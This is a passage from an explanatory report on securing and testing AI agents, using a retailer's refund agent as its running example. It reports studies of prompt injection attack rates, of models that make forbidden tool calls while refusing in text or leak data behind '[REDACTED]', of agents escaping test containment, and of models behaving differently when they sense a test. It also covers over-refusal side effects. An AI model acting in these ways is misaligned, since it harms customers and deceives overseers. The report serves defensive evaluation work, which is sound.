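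*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of test tasks for agents, with "comparable task performance". That is a strong result, but a company must still write the policies and handle work in which the agent has to read a message before deciding what to do. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) says that CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, whose flexibility makes them hard to verify before they run and weakens the guarantees. The retailer would gain less from CaMeL than an office would, because the retailer's refund cases all follow much the same plan, which a programmer can write once.

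Like the permission checks, separation can't tell whether the kettle is really cracked. The reading model will enter "broken" on the form either way.

### Checking each tool call

The retailer's program that compares each payment request with the refund limits is a rule check. It doesn't read the email, so clever wording has no effect on it.

Live checks cannot enforce every rule. To identify which rules are suitable, *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) asks whether software can observe the event before it takes effect, whether the rule is clear enough to automate, whether there is time to intervene, and whether records could later prove what happened. "One refund per item" passes easily, but "Be generous to loyal customers" is too vague to automate and needs a person's judgement. The paper warns that forcing such vague rules into live checks can block useful work without making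 the agent much more trustworthy.

A rule check also misses harm that the company forgot to prohibit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write to almost any file. An employee outside the privileged IT team asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting records that investigators might need. A rule about who may request a deletion would have prevented this. Checks on single calls can also miss a series of calls that are harmless individually but harmful together.

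Rule checks add little delay, but they block some legitimate work. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that their rules fired in 3.8% of 3,887 runs in which the user asked only for permitted data. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, caused 92 of the 147 false alarms. In one case, it had already found the single setting the user wanted, but then requested the entire configuration. Many security teams would be glad that the rule fired there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused no false alarms, so how often the same rules interrupt legitimate work may depend heavily on which model a company uses.

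Learned checks can also catch suspicious calls that no rule describes. Koch and Wellbrock cite ToolSafe, which examines each step before the agent takes it. It reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average, and agents under attack completed more of their legitimate tasks. But about a third of the harmful calls still got through, so a payment limit should stay a fixed rule.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

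An agent can write "I'm sorry, this item isn't eligible for a refund" after it has already sent the money. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six leading models for this in February 2026. They gave each model simulated tools in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, then tried to persuade it to misuse them. In one set of runs, they also told the models to verify that each action was authorised, yet still found 219 cases in which a model made a forbidden call and then refused the request in its final reply.

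The rate depended heavily on the model and its instructions. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the safety instructions, the rates ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek. These models are old, and current ones may do much better. But the problem had not disappeared by October, when *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models. It first gave each model harmful requests in an ordinary chat, then matching requests with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools.

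One reason is that some models decline a request only after they have issued the tool call, as *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes. Another is that developers have mostly taught and tested refusal on written answers rather than tool calls. Training a model to write "I can't help with that" doesn't necessarily make it less likely to produce a payment request.

Gupta and colleagues looked inside the models for evidence of this and found that a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. In all five, a weaker pattern predicted unsafe calls fairly well (0.76 to 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the weaker pattern is only part of the cause, because most models still made the majority of their unsafe calls when the researchers restored it to its chat level. Where restoring it did help, the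 model usually made no call at all instead of a safer one.

Extra training is not yet a dependable fix. *Before Retrieval Begins* reports a small trial in which training on written refusals also reduced harmful tool calls in some models. Other models stopped using their tools even for harmless requests. If the retailer's agent did this, it would never issue refunds.

Blocking forbidden calls doesn't make a model less likely to attempt them. When Cartagena and Teixeira turned on their rule checks, the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. The checks also removed personal details from what the tools returned, and leaks of personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points under ordinary instructions. In one run, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it and decided not to help, but then chose to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and requested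 four secret credentials. The rules blocked the request. Without them, there would have been no access control to stop it.

### Checking the reply and passing cases to people

An output filter checks the agent's reply for things like another customer's address, a suspicious link or a promise that the retailer can't keep. It can block a bad message but can't reverse a payment the agent has already made. A filter that checks only the reply can also miss leaks elsewhere. Cartagena and Teixeira found that GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply while putting the real personal data into a tool call. The filter therefore has to check everything that leaves the system, including tool calls. The check delays each reply, and it will sometimes block a legitimate one, such as the answer to a customer who has asked which delivery address is on file.

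The last guardrail, escalation, passes a case to a person. It covers matters that no rule can settle, such as whether a blurred photograph shows a crack. But it works only if something triggers it, so a fraudulent claim that looks ordinary will not reach a person. The agent's own uncertainty is a weak trigger because hostile text can influence it too. It is safer to use fixed triggers, such as an email that doesn't match the order record or a customer's third breakage in a year. Each escalation costs the retailer about £1 and keeps the customer waiting. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

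### How current models hold up

Recent models resist prompt injection far better than those of a year ago. In an older test by the security company Gray Swan, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt and 33.6% after ten, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. On Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time after one attempt and 0.7% after ten. The two tests used different attacks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

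The choice of model still matters a great deal. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the rest. Anthropic published these results about its own product, though Gray Swan ran the tests. The type of work matters too. Most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when the agent was operating a computer through its screen. None succeeded when it was calling ordinary software tools, as the refund agent does.

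Defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks generally do worse against attackers who adapt. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87% of attempts succeeded without extra safeguards, and 12.80% succeeded with a learned filter on the text returned by tools. Even with the filter, the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive, because real attackers rarely know the exact system they face and may be detected if they try repeatedly.

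All the successful attacks in the unfiltered test were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate safeguard against cyber security misuse had redirected about 64% of the requests to it. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. The safeguard had therefore weakened protection against another threat, which a company would miss if it tested each safeguard separately.

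Learned checks have worked better in combination. In 110 browser scenarios, attackers succeeded in 2.64% of attempts when Anthropic turned off the extra safeguards. No attempts succeeded when it used one learned check to filter incoming text and another to block dangerous tool calls.

Syed and colleagues caution against comparing such results directly because the defences act at different points, so these figures can't rank filters, rules and separation designs. It is better to choose among them by how each one fails. A learned filter can catch an attack that nobody foresaw, but can also miss one for no obvious reason. A fixed rule is reliable, but covers only what its author thought to write down. A separation design prevents hostile text from choosing the agent's actions, but those actions may still rely on false information from the text. The retailer should use rules for payments and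 separation for reading emails, and add a learned filter if the possible losses justify the false alarms.

### When the remaining risk is acceptable

No layer has to be perfect if several must fail before an attack succeeds. Suppose the agent follows one hostile email in 100 and the filter misses one in 20. If these failures are unrelated, one hostile email in 2,000 succeeds. A company that receives 20 hostile emails a month would then see a successful attack about once every eight years. But the filter and the agent may both be language models, and wording that gets past the filter may well work on the agent too. In the worst case, the filter misses every email that the agent would follow, and an attack succeeds about every five months.

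The retailer's caps of £50 per payment and £20,000 a day don't have this weakness, because they apply whatever the email contains. Under these limits, a dishonest customer gains little from prompt injection, since lying about the kettle would work about as well. Retailers have always lost some money to such lies and can budget for the losses.

The same reasoning applies to searching public information, sorting emails into queues, drafting replies for a person to send, and booking appointments that either side can cancel. In each case, the agent can do little harm before someone notices, and the company can undo most of it. Syed and colleagues put information retrieval and checked drafts in their lowest risk tier and scheduling in the next tier up. They class managing financial accounts as high risk, so the refund agent's risk is acceptable only because its limits are small.

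Layers of imperfect checks are not enough when a single successful attack would do serious or permanent harm, as it could if an agent can pay new bank accounts, change access rights, delete live data or make decisions about medical treatment. The same is true of an agent that reads strangers' emails, can search every customer record and can write to any address, even though each of those abilities seems ordinary. The retailer can make such an agent much safer by letting it open only the order in question and reply only to the address on that order.

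## Testing the agent before release

Limits and guardrails cap what a mistake can cost the retailer, but the retailer still doesn't know how often its agent makes one. Until the retailer knows, an employee has to approve every refund. Handling the cracked kettle correctly in a demonstration for the finance director shows that the agent can do the task, but not how often it will make mistakes when it does the task 16,000 times a month for customers who all write differently.

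### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the whole task, it completes a ten-step task 90% of the time (0.99<sup>10</sup>) and a fifty-step task 61% of the time (0.99<sup>50</sup>). This is why an agent that does well on short tasks can do much worse on long ones. But the calculation holds only if the agent never repairs a mistake and its errors are independent, and neither is usually true.

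An agent that mistypes an order number may see the error message and try again. If it corrects half its mistakes this way, its success rate over fifty steps rises from 61% to 78%. Current agents are often bad at this. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models through 507 simulated business tasks. In about 80% of failures, averaged over 14 models, the main symptom was that the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. Sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. The retailer's double refund, in which the agent misreads "pending" as a failure, is a similar problem.

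Steps can also fail together. Suppose one customer in a hundred writes in Welsh, and the agent misreads every step of those cases but makes no mistakes in the rest. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and so does a whole fifty-step task. The retailer therefore can't reliably estimate the success rate per task from the success rate per step, and has to test whole refunds.

Shared causes of failure also make a second agent less useful for checking the first one's work, just as a filter and an agent may both fail on the same hostile email. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying the success rates of components without evidence that they fail independently, and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Trying again may not help either. On one type of task in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage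 analysis, 11 of 13 agents failed every task at least once in three attempts.

### One success or a run of successes

Researchers summarise repeated attempts in two ways that are easy to confuse. For an agent that succeeds with probability p on each independent try, Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give:

- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>
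- pass^k, the chance that all k tries succeed, which is p<sup>k</sup>

An agent that succeeds on 90% of tries will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight tries, but it will succeed on all eight only 43% of the time. One success is enough for a programmer who can run a coding agent eight times and keep a version that works. The retailer needs the agent to succeed every time, because each customer gets its first attempt and eight customers with the same complaint should get the same answer.

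The choice of measure can change which model a company should buy. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran each model five times on each of a set of difficult programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 36. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 9.

Testers can't calculate either measure from an average success rate alone. The 43% figure is correct only if the agent has a 90% chance of success on every task. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has the same average, but it succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of tasks. It is also much easier to manage, because the retailer can find out which claims it gets wrong and send those to staff. Testers therefore need to calculate pass^k for each task and average the results.

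Even for one task, raising the observed success rate to the eighth power tends to overestimate the chance that eight runs all succeed when there are few runs to go on. If an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, this calculation gives 43%. The unbiased method that Milletarì and Kundu describe takes every possible group of eight from the 20 runs and calculates the share in which all eight succeeded, which is 35%.

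Li and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at each task. The tasks included refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. A simulated customer revealed some facts only when the agent asked for them. After each attempt, software compared the database with the correct result and marked the attempt as failed if any change was wrong, missing or unnecessary.

| Model | Success on one try | Success on all 20 tries |
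|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 47% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57% | 18% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52% | 11% |

If Claude Opus 5 had had a 66.5% chance of completing each task on any given try, it would have succeeded on all 20 tries for only about three tasks in 10,000. It did so for nearly half the tasks, so most of its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same success rate on a single try, but a company could learn which tasks GPT-6 Astra tends to fail and work around them. Kimi-K3's failures are spread over many tasks that it can sometimes do.

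Running each test case once doesn't show whether an agent can pass it reliably. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 tasks at least once over repeated runs but only 12 of them every time. An agent can be inconsistent even when its overall score is steady. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable total score from run to run but was the least consistent model on individual tasks, because better results on some tasks offset worse results on others.

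### Four dimensions of reliability

The retailer wants more than the same answer every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) identifies four concerns that recur when engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power judge whether a system is dependable. Together, these concerns make up reliability, which is distinct from the average success rate.

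| Dimension | What it means | How the researchers measure it | A failure in the refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent behaves the same way when the same task comes up again | Repeated runs, comparing outcomes, steps taken and cost | It pays for the kettle on Monday and refuses an identical claim on Tuesday |
| Robustness | It copes with changes that shouldn't matter | Success rate after a change, divided by the normal success rate | It understands "refund" but not "money back" |
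| Predictability | Its stated confidence matches how often it is right | The gap between confidence and results | It is 95% sure of decisions that are wrong a third of the time |
| Safety | Its failures are rare and mild | How often it breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | It refunds £320 instead of £32 |

They measure outcome consistency with the formula

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

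where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Suppose the retailer runs three claims five times each. The agent gets the first right five times, the second four times and the third never. Their scores are 1, (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and 1, which average 0.79. The third claim raises the score although the agent never gets it right, so the figure means little without the success rate beside it, here 60%. Five runs are also very few. An agent that tossed a coin each time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five tosses can't split evenly and often come out lopsided.

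The formula for safety multiplies how often the agent breaks a rule by how serious the breach is on average:

Safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a breach) × (average severity of those breaches)

A low-severity breach scores 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 10 of 200 test claims, with eight low-severity breaches and two high-severity ones. The breach rate is 10 / 200 = 0.05 and the average severity is (8 × 0.25 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 0.4, so the safety score is 1 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.98.

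A second agent that breaks a rule in only four claims, always with high severity, also scores 0.98. Most retailers would prefer the first agent, which commits half as many serious breaches. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters, but their safety score is also an average. Counting the serious breaches separately is safer.

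### Fifteen models, five runs each

The researchers applied these measures to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers used two benchmarks, which are public sets of test tasks with a scoring method. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent handles simulated customer service conversations. The researchers used 26 of its tasks, all about airline bookings.

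Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, including typos and abbreviations like those of real users, and ran the tasks again. In other runs they renamed fields and changed date formats in the tools, or made tool calls fail with timeouts and similar faults. After each task the model rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the records for rule violations and graded their severity.

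Success rates rose steadily over the two years. Overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. The average conceals uneven progress:

- Recent models break rules much less often on the airline tasks, and their confidence is closer to their actual success rate.
- Most models coped well with tool faults and changed formats.
- Outcome consistency stayed low in every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.
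- Rewording the instructions still caused trouble, to very different degrees in different models.
- On GAIA, models did not get better at telling which of their own answers were wrong, and some recent ones got worse.

The most common rule breach on the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund. Most models' confidence on those tasks didn't usefully indicate whether they had succeeded, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The retailer therefore shouldn't let its agent issue refunds based on the agent's confidence alone.

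The good result for tool faults should be treated with some caution. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of calls, but in their published procedure, the testing software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. So only about 2% of calls end in a lasting failure. An agent that did well in this test might still struggle if the payment system were down for an hour.

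Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used only one harness for each benchmark, and another might have produced a different profile. GPT-4o's safety judgements may be wrong. Where the models allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. There were only 26 airline tasks, so each one moves a score by almost four percentage points.

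All three companies have since released stronger models, but later results in Li and colleagues and *ExpertCrowd-SWE* show that inconsistency has persisted. For 38 programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in some runs but not others, and the same was true of GPT-6 Astra for 21 tasks. It is less clear whether the newest models also remain sensitive to rewording.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

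Two imperfect models with the same success rate can differ greatly in how consistently and predictably they fail, so a company that waits for a more capable model may not get a more reliable one. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it is well calibrated if it always reports complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but they call the argument that more capable models should therefore eventually be reliable "practically vacuous". Models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

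The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 supports them on the second point. The argument about harder tests is weaker for a company, because a claim for a cracked kettle won't be any harder to handle next year. A model could become nearly perfect at small refunds while still failing the latest benchmark. That hadn't happened when Li and colleagues ran their tests. The best model on retail tasks, Kimi-K3, succeeded 82% of the time on one try. Those tasks take four or five actions on average and are probably harder than most kettle claims, so the retailer's agent may already do better, but the retailer can only find out by testing it.

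### How a test can mislead

The test itself may contain errors. The airline part of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks, but a later review found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers in the answer key and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26. Success rates were clearly higher on these 26 tasks than on the original 50. The models also seemed less overconfident, since a model that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

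The retailer would probably use its employees' past decisions as an answer key, which also contain errors. If employees got 3% of past claims wrong, a perfect agent would score 97%, and an agent that copied all their mistakes would score 100%. Someone needs to review each case where the agent and the employee disagreed and decide who was right.

Public scores are also a poor guide to a particular deployment, because they depend on the harness. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, after it was switched to a different harness and some grading errors were corrected. Princeton then declared the benchmark solved. Koch and Wellbrock cite research showing that flaws in a benchmark's design can misstate performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so an agent that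 succeeds 40% of the time could appear to succeed 80% of the time.

Many tests use a language model as the judge because people are slow and expensive. Li and colleagues used two models to check whether 19,390 messages from their simulated customers stuck to the facts of the task. Two people then reviewed 120 of these messages. They largely agreed with the models about the messages that passed, but confirmed far fewer of the problems the models flagged. The retailer can check payments without a judge, using ordinary code to compare the database before and after each run. It might use a judge to check whether replies are accurate and polite, and have an employee review a sample of both the passes and the failures.

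A test should check the final state of the database as well as the agent's reply. In many of the failed attempts that Li and colleagues recorded, the agent made valid changes to the database and ended the conversation normally, and only the final state showed that the task was incomplete or wrong.

The test environment is often much tidier than the real one. The retail database in those tests has 86 rows, and the simulated customer is cooperative and never changes their mind. A real retailer has millions of records, and some of its customers lie, attach blurred photographs or ask for a refund and then decide they want a replacement. Some agents that companies judged capable in internal tests have gone on to fail in front of customers. Hsu and colleagues want testers to report, with every result, how closely the test matched the real deployment, including its tools, data, permissions, response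 times and failures.

Agents may also behave differently when they are being tested. Some models have written in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, and in such cases a model may follow the rules more carefully than it would with a real customer. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, since invented names and neat order numbers can themselves change a model's behaviour. It is unclear how much this matters for routine tasks such as refunds.

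The retailer can reduce both problems by letting the agent work on live requests with payments switched off, while employees decide the same cases as usual. Because the requests are real, the agent has fewer clues that nothing is at stake. If it breaks more rules than it did in the staged tests, those tests understated how often it breaks them. The agent still needs separate test credentials, since Pan and colleagues cite cyber security evaluations in which agents got past their containment and affected real systems.

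### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the retailer runs the agent once on each of 300 randomly chosen past requests for small refunds and finds no serious errors. An agent that makes a serious error in 1% of cases would have a 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, chance of producing this result. The retailer can therefore rule out error rates above 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. The rate could still be just below 1%, which would mean nearly 160 bad refunds on 16,000 requests a month.

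To rule out error rates above 0.1%, the retailer needs a number of runs n for which 0.999<sup>n</sup> is no more than 0.05. That is about 3,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean runs is three divided by the error rate:

| Clean runs | Error rate ruled out | Bad refunds still possible each month |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1% | About 160 |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | About 16 |
| 48,000 | Above 1 in 16,000 | About 1 |

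With even one serious error in 300 runs, the true error rate could be as high as 1.6%, or about 250 bad refunds a month.

The more harm an error does, the further down this table the retailer needs to go. If each bad refund loses £25, 160 of them cost £4,000 a month, much less than the £16,000 it would cost to have employees check every small refund. So 300 clean runs on realistic cases would be enough to let the agent pay without approval, if ordinary wrong payments were the only concern. But the agent might also send one customer's address to another. Even 16 such mistakes a month would be unacceptable, and ruling out more than one a month would take 48,000 clean runs, or three months' worth of small requests. The retailer has to prevent these errors by restricting which records the agent can open, and use testing to confirm that the restriction works.

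The retailer can easily collect 3,000 past requests because it receives that many small ones in less than six days. Checking every result by hand would take 150 hours and cost £3,000 at the earlier rate of £1 each. Code can do most of this checking by comparing the agent's payments with what employees paid, leaving people to check only those that differ.

The 3,000 runs need to be on 3,000 different requests. Milletarì and Kundu show why with a formula for the variance of an average score, which measures how much the score would change if someone repeated the whole test with new tasks:

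Variance = (v + q/N) / M

Here M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs per task, v measures how much the chance of success differs between tasks, and q measures the randomness within each task. More runs per task reduce only the term containing q, while more tasks reduce both terms. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, when the correct figure was 7.3.

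Running the agent 30 times on each of 100 emails would give the retailer much weaker evidence than running it once on each of 3,000 emails. Suppose one customer in a hundred makes a type of claim that the agent always gets wrong. A sample of 100 emails has a 37% chance of containing no such claim, and repeating those emails won't reveal the problem. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how consistently the agent handles the same email.

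Random samples also contain few of the cases that do the most harm. If 20 of the retailer's 20,000 monthly requests are hostile, a sample of 3,000 will include about three. Pan and colleagues recommend borrowing from accelerated testing, in which engineers put a product under more stress than normal. For the agent, this means a separate set of tests full of hidden instructions, contradictory records and failing tools. The agent will fail these tests much more often than it fails in normal use, so the retailer needs to adjust for how often such cases occur. If the agent mishandles 5% of hostile requests and receives 20 a month, it will mishandle about one a month.

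### Setting the pass mark first

Hsu and colleagues recommend setting minimum results, which they call floors, before the first run. An agent that misses a safety floor fails, however good its average is. They also keep the measures separate so that a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. The tests should cover ordinary and difficult work, cases just outside the boundary, faults, conflicting instructions and deliberate attacks. For small refunds, the retailer's floors might look like this:

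| Test | Cases and runs | Minimum result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | 3,000 past requests, one run each | At most 60 wrong decisions, and no other customer's data in any reply |
| Consistency | 200 of those requests, eight runs each | The same decision all eight times on at least 190 |
| Rewording | The same 200 requests in different words | At least 98% of the original success rate |
| Tool faults | 300 requests with timeouts, "pending" replies or missing data | No double payments |
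| Hostile and out-of-bounds requests | 300 requests, including hidden instructions and reports of injuries | No payments outside the limits, and every injury passed to staff |

If 60 of 3,000 decisions were wrong, or 2%, the retailer could conclude that the true error rate is below about 2.5%. That leaves some margin below 4%, the rate at which checking small refunds starts to save more money than it costs. In the last test, the retailer should also count the forbidden payments that the agent attempted and the software blocked. These aren't failures of the deployment, but a large number means that the retailer is relying heavily on one piece of code.

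Setting minimum standards before testing matters most when a launch date is close, because a team that sees 70 wrong decisions before choosing a limit can easily persuade itself that 70 is acceptable. A less obvious problem is that repeated attempts make it more likely that an agent will pass by chance. An agent with a 1% rate of serious errors has a 5% chance of passing a 300-run test that allows none. If the team makes ten small changes to the instructions, none of which helps, and tests each version on 300 new requests, there is about a 40% chance that at least one version passes. Reusing the same requests is worse, because the team may have fixed only those particular cases. Whether the retailer or an independent assessor runs the tests, someone should record every attempt and keep a set of unused requests for the final one.

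An agent that misses a floor may still be useful with less autonomy. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably could be a good assistant but would be unacceptable working alone. The retailer could have the agent prepare refunds for an employee to approve, as it already does for larger amounts. It could also narrow the boundary. Suppose the agent makes 75 wrong decisions on the ordinary claims, 40 of them about late parcels. The retailer can send claims about late parcels to staff, write down the narrower boundary, and test the agent again on requests that weren't in earlier tests, but it shouldn't raise the limit to 80.

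## Making human approval work

Having an employee approve every refund between £50 and £500 protects the retailer only if the employee notices when a prepared refund is wrong.

### Before, during and after an action

Human oversight covers the arrangements by which people monitor, approve, correct or stop an agent. A person can approve an action before it happens, intervene while the agent is working, or review the work afterwards. Whichever they do, they need knowledge, time and authority:

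| Form | What the person must know | Time they need | Authority they need | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before | What exactly the action will do, and what the policy allows | Enough to check the facts before deciding | To refuse or change the action | An employee compares a £180 refund with the order and the photograph |
| Intervention during | What the agent has done so far, and what normal work looks like | To notice a problem before the next harmful step | To pause the agent without asking a manager | A supervisor sees refunds for one kettle rise tenfold and pauses them |
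| Review afterwards | What the agent actually did, from records it did not write | To examine a proper sample | To reverse mistakes and tighten the limits | Someone rechecks 100 of last week's small refunds |

An employee who sees only "Refund £180: approve or reject?" can refuse but has no basis for doing so. An employee whose manager counts approvals per hour may have the facts but no time to read them. Authority is often unclear too. HFS Research's *Humans at the Helm of AI*, a survey of 505 senior executives, found that only 26% said human judgement ultimately prevails when it conflicts with an AI recommendation. Only 18% said their leaders and teams could clearly see how AI reaches its decisions. The survey, co-produced by the company Altimetrik, asked about AI in general rather than agents specifically.

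People can intervene only if they are watching the agent, and they rarely are. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked. Instead, they set limits beforehand, agreed a plan with the agent, split the work into small pieces and checked the results. That may be a sensible use of their time, but it leaves nobody ready to step in. However, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, even though they also let more actions through automatically.

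The right form of human review depends on how much harm an action can do before someone corrects it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends records and a later check for low-risk steps, and a preview or explicit approval for high-impact ones. The retailer can't easily recover a refund once it has paid, so reviewing small refunds afterwards mainly helps it avoid repeating a mistake.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises what overseers must be able to do: watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or disregard it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

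Neither duty applies yet, because both are among the postponed high-risk rules. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to the law firm VdA. The list is a fair test of whether a refund agent's reviewers can do their job, even if the agent falls outside these rules.

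### What 3,600 approvals achieve

The earlier estimate for refunds between £50 and £500 allowed three minutes per check, but two minutes is probably more realistic when customers are queuing. At that rate, the 3,600 approvals take 120 hours a month and cost £2,400. Suppose 2% of the prepared refunds, or 72 a month, are wrong, and reviewers catch half of them. If the average error is £200, the reviewers save the retailer £7,200 a month and miss errors worth another £7,200.

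In this case, the approvals are worth their £2,400 cost if reviewers catch at least 12 of the 72 errors, or one in six. Spending a third minute on each check would cost another £1,200 a month, and would pay for itself if reviewers caught six more errors. The retailer can't decide whether to keep the approvals or lengthen the checks without knowing how many errors its reviewers catch now, and that number may fall as they get used to the agent.

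### How supervising an agent can weaken the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an agent has to check its work while doing their own. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. It also asks for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes errors harder to notice. Over time, people who no longer do the underlying work lose the skill to judge it.

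In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Using several agents also gives people more to review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before anything visibly goes wrong.

The retailer's reviewers avoid one of these problems because checking refunds is their whole job. But their work is more repetitive than that of most people who work with agents.

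*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured missed errors directly in three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that operates a web browser. One task in the first study was to find out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and people working with the agent got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The researchers later built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster, but it didn't make them meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach was reasonable.

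Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, also found that people were often confident when they had missed an error. They gave 36 people six programming tasks each, in two rounds. In one task per round, the agent's code passed the visible checks but contained a hidden mistake. Participants fixed it in 10 of 36 cases in the first round and, after seeing their results, in 18 of 35 in the second. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the mistake, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The more skilled programmers caught more mistakes, but people who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. The retailer should therefore choose reviewers who know refunds well, whether or not they know much about AI.

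Dhanorkar and colleagues describe some of the shortcuts behind such misses. Developers said they treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The accounts are self-reported, and 12 of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers.

The evidence for automation bias is older and broader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies of aviation and monitoring tasks in which people overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag, and acted on its bad advice. It also cites studies of AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, so these studies don't provide a figure for refund reviewers.

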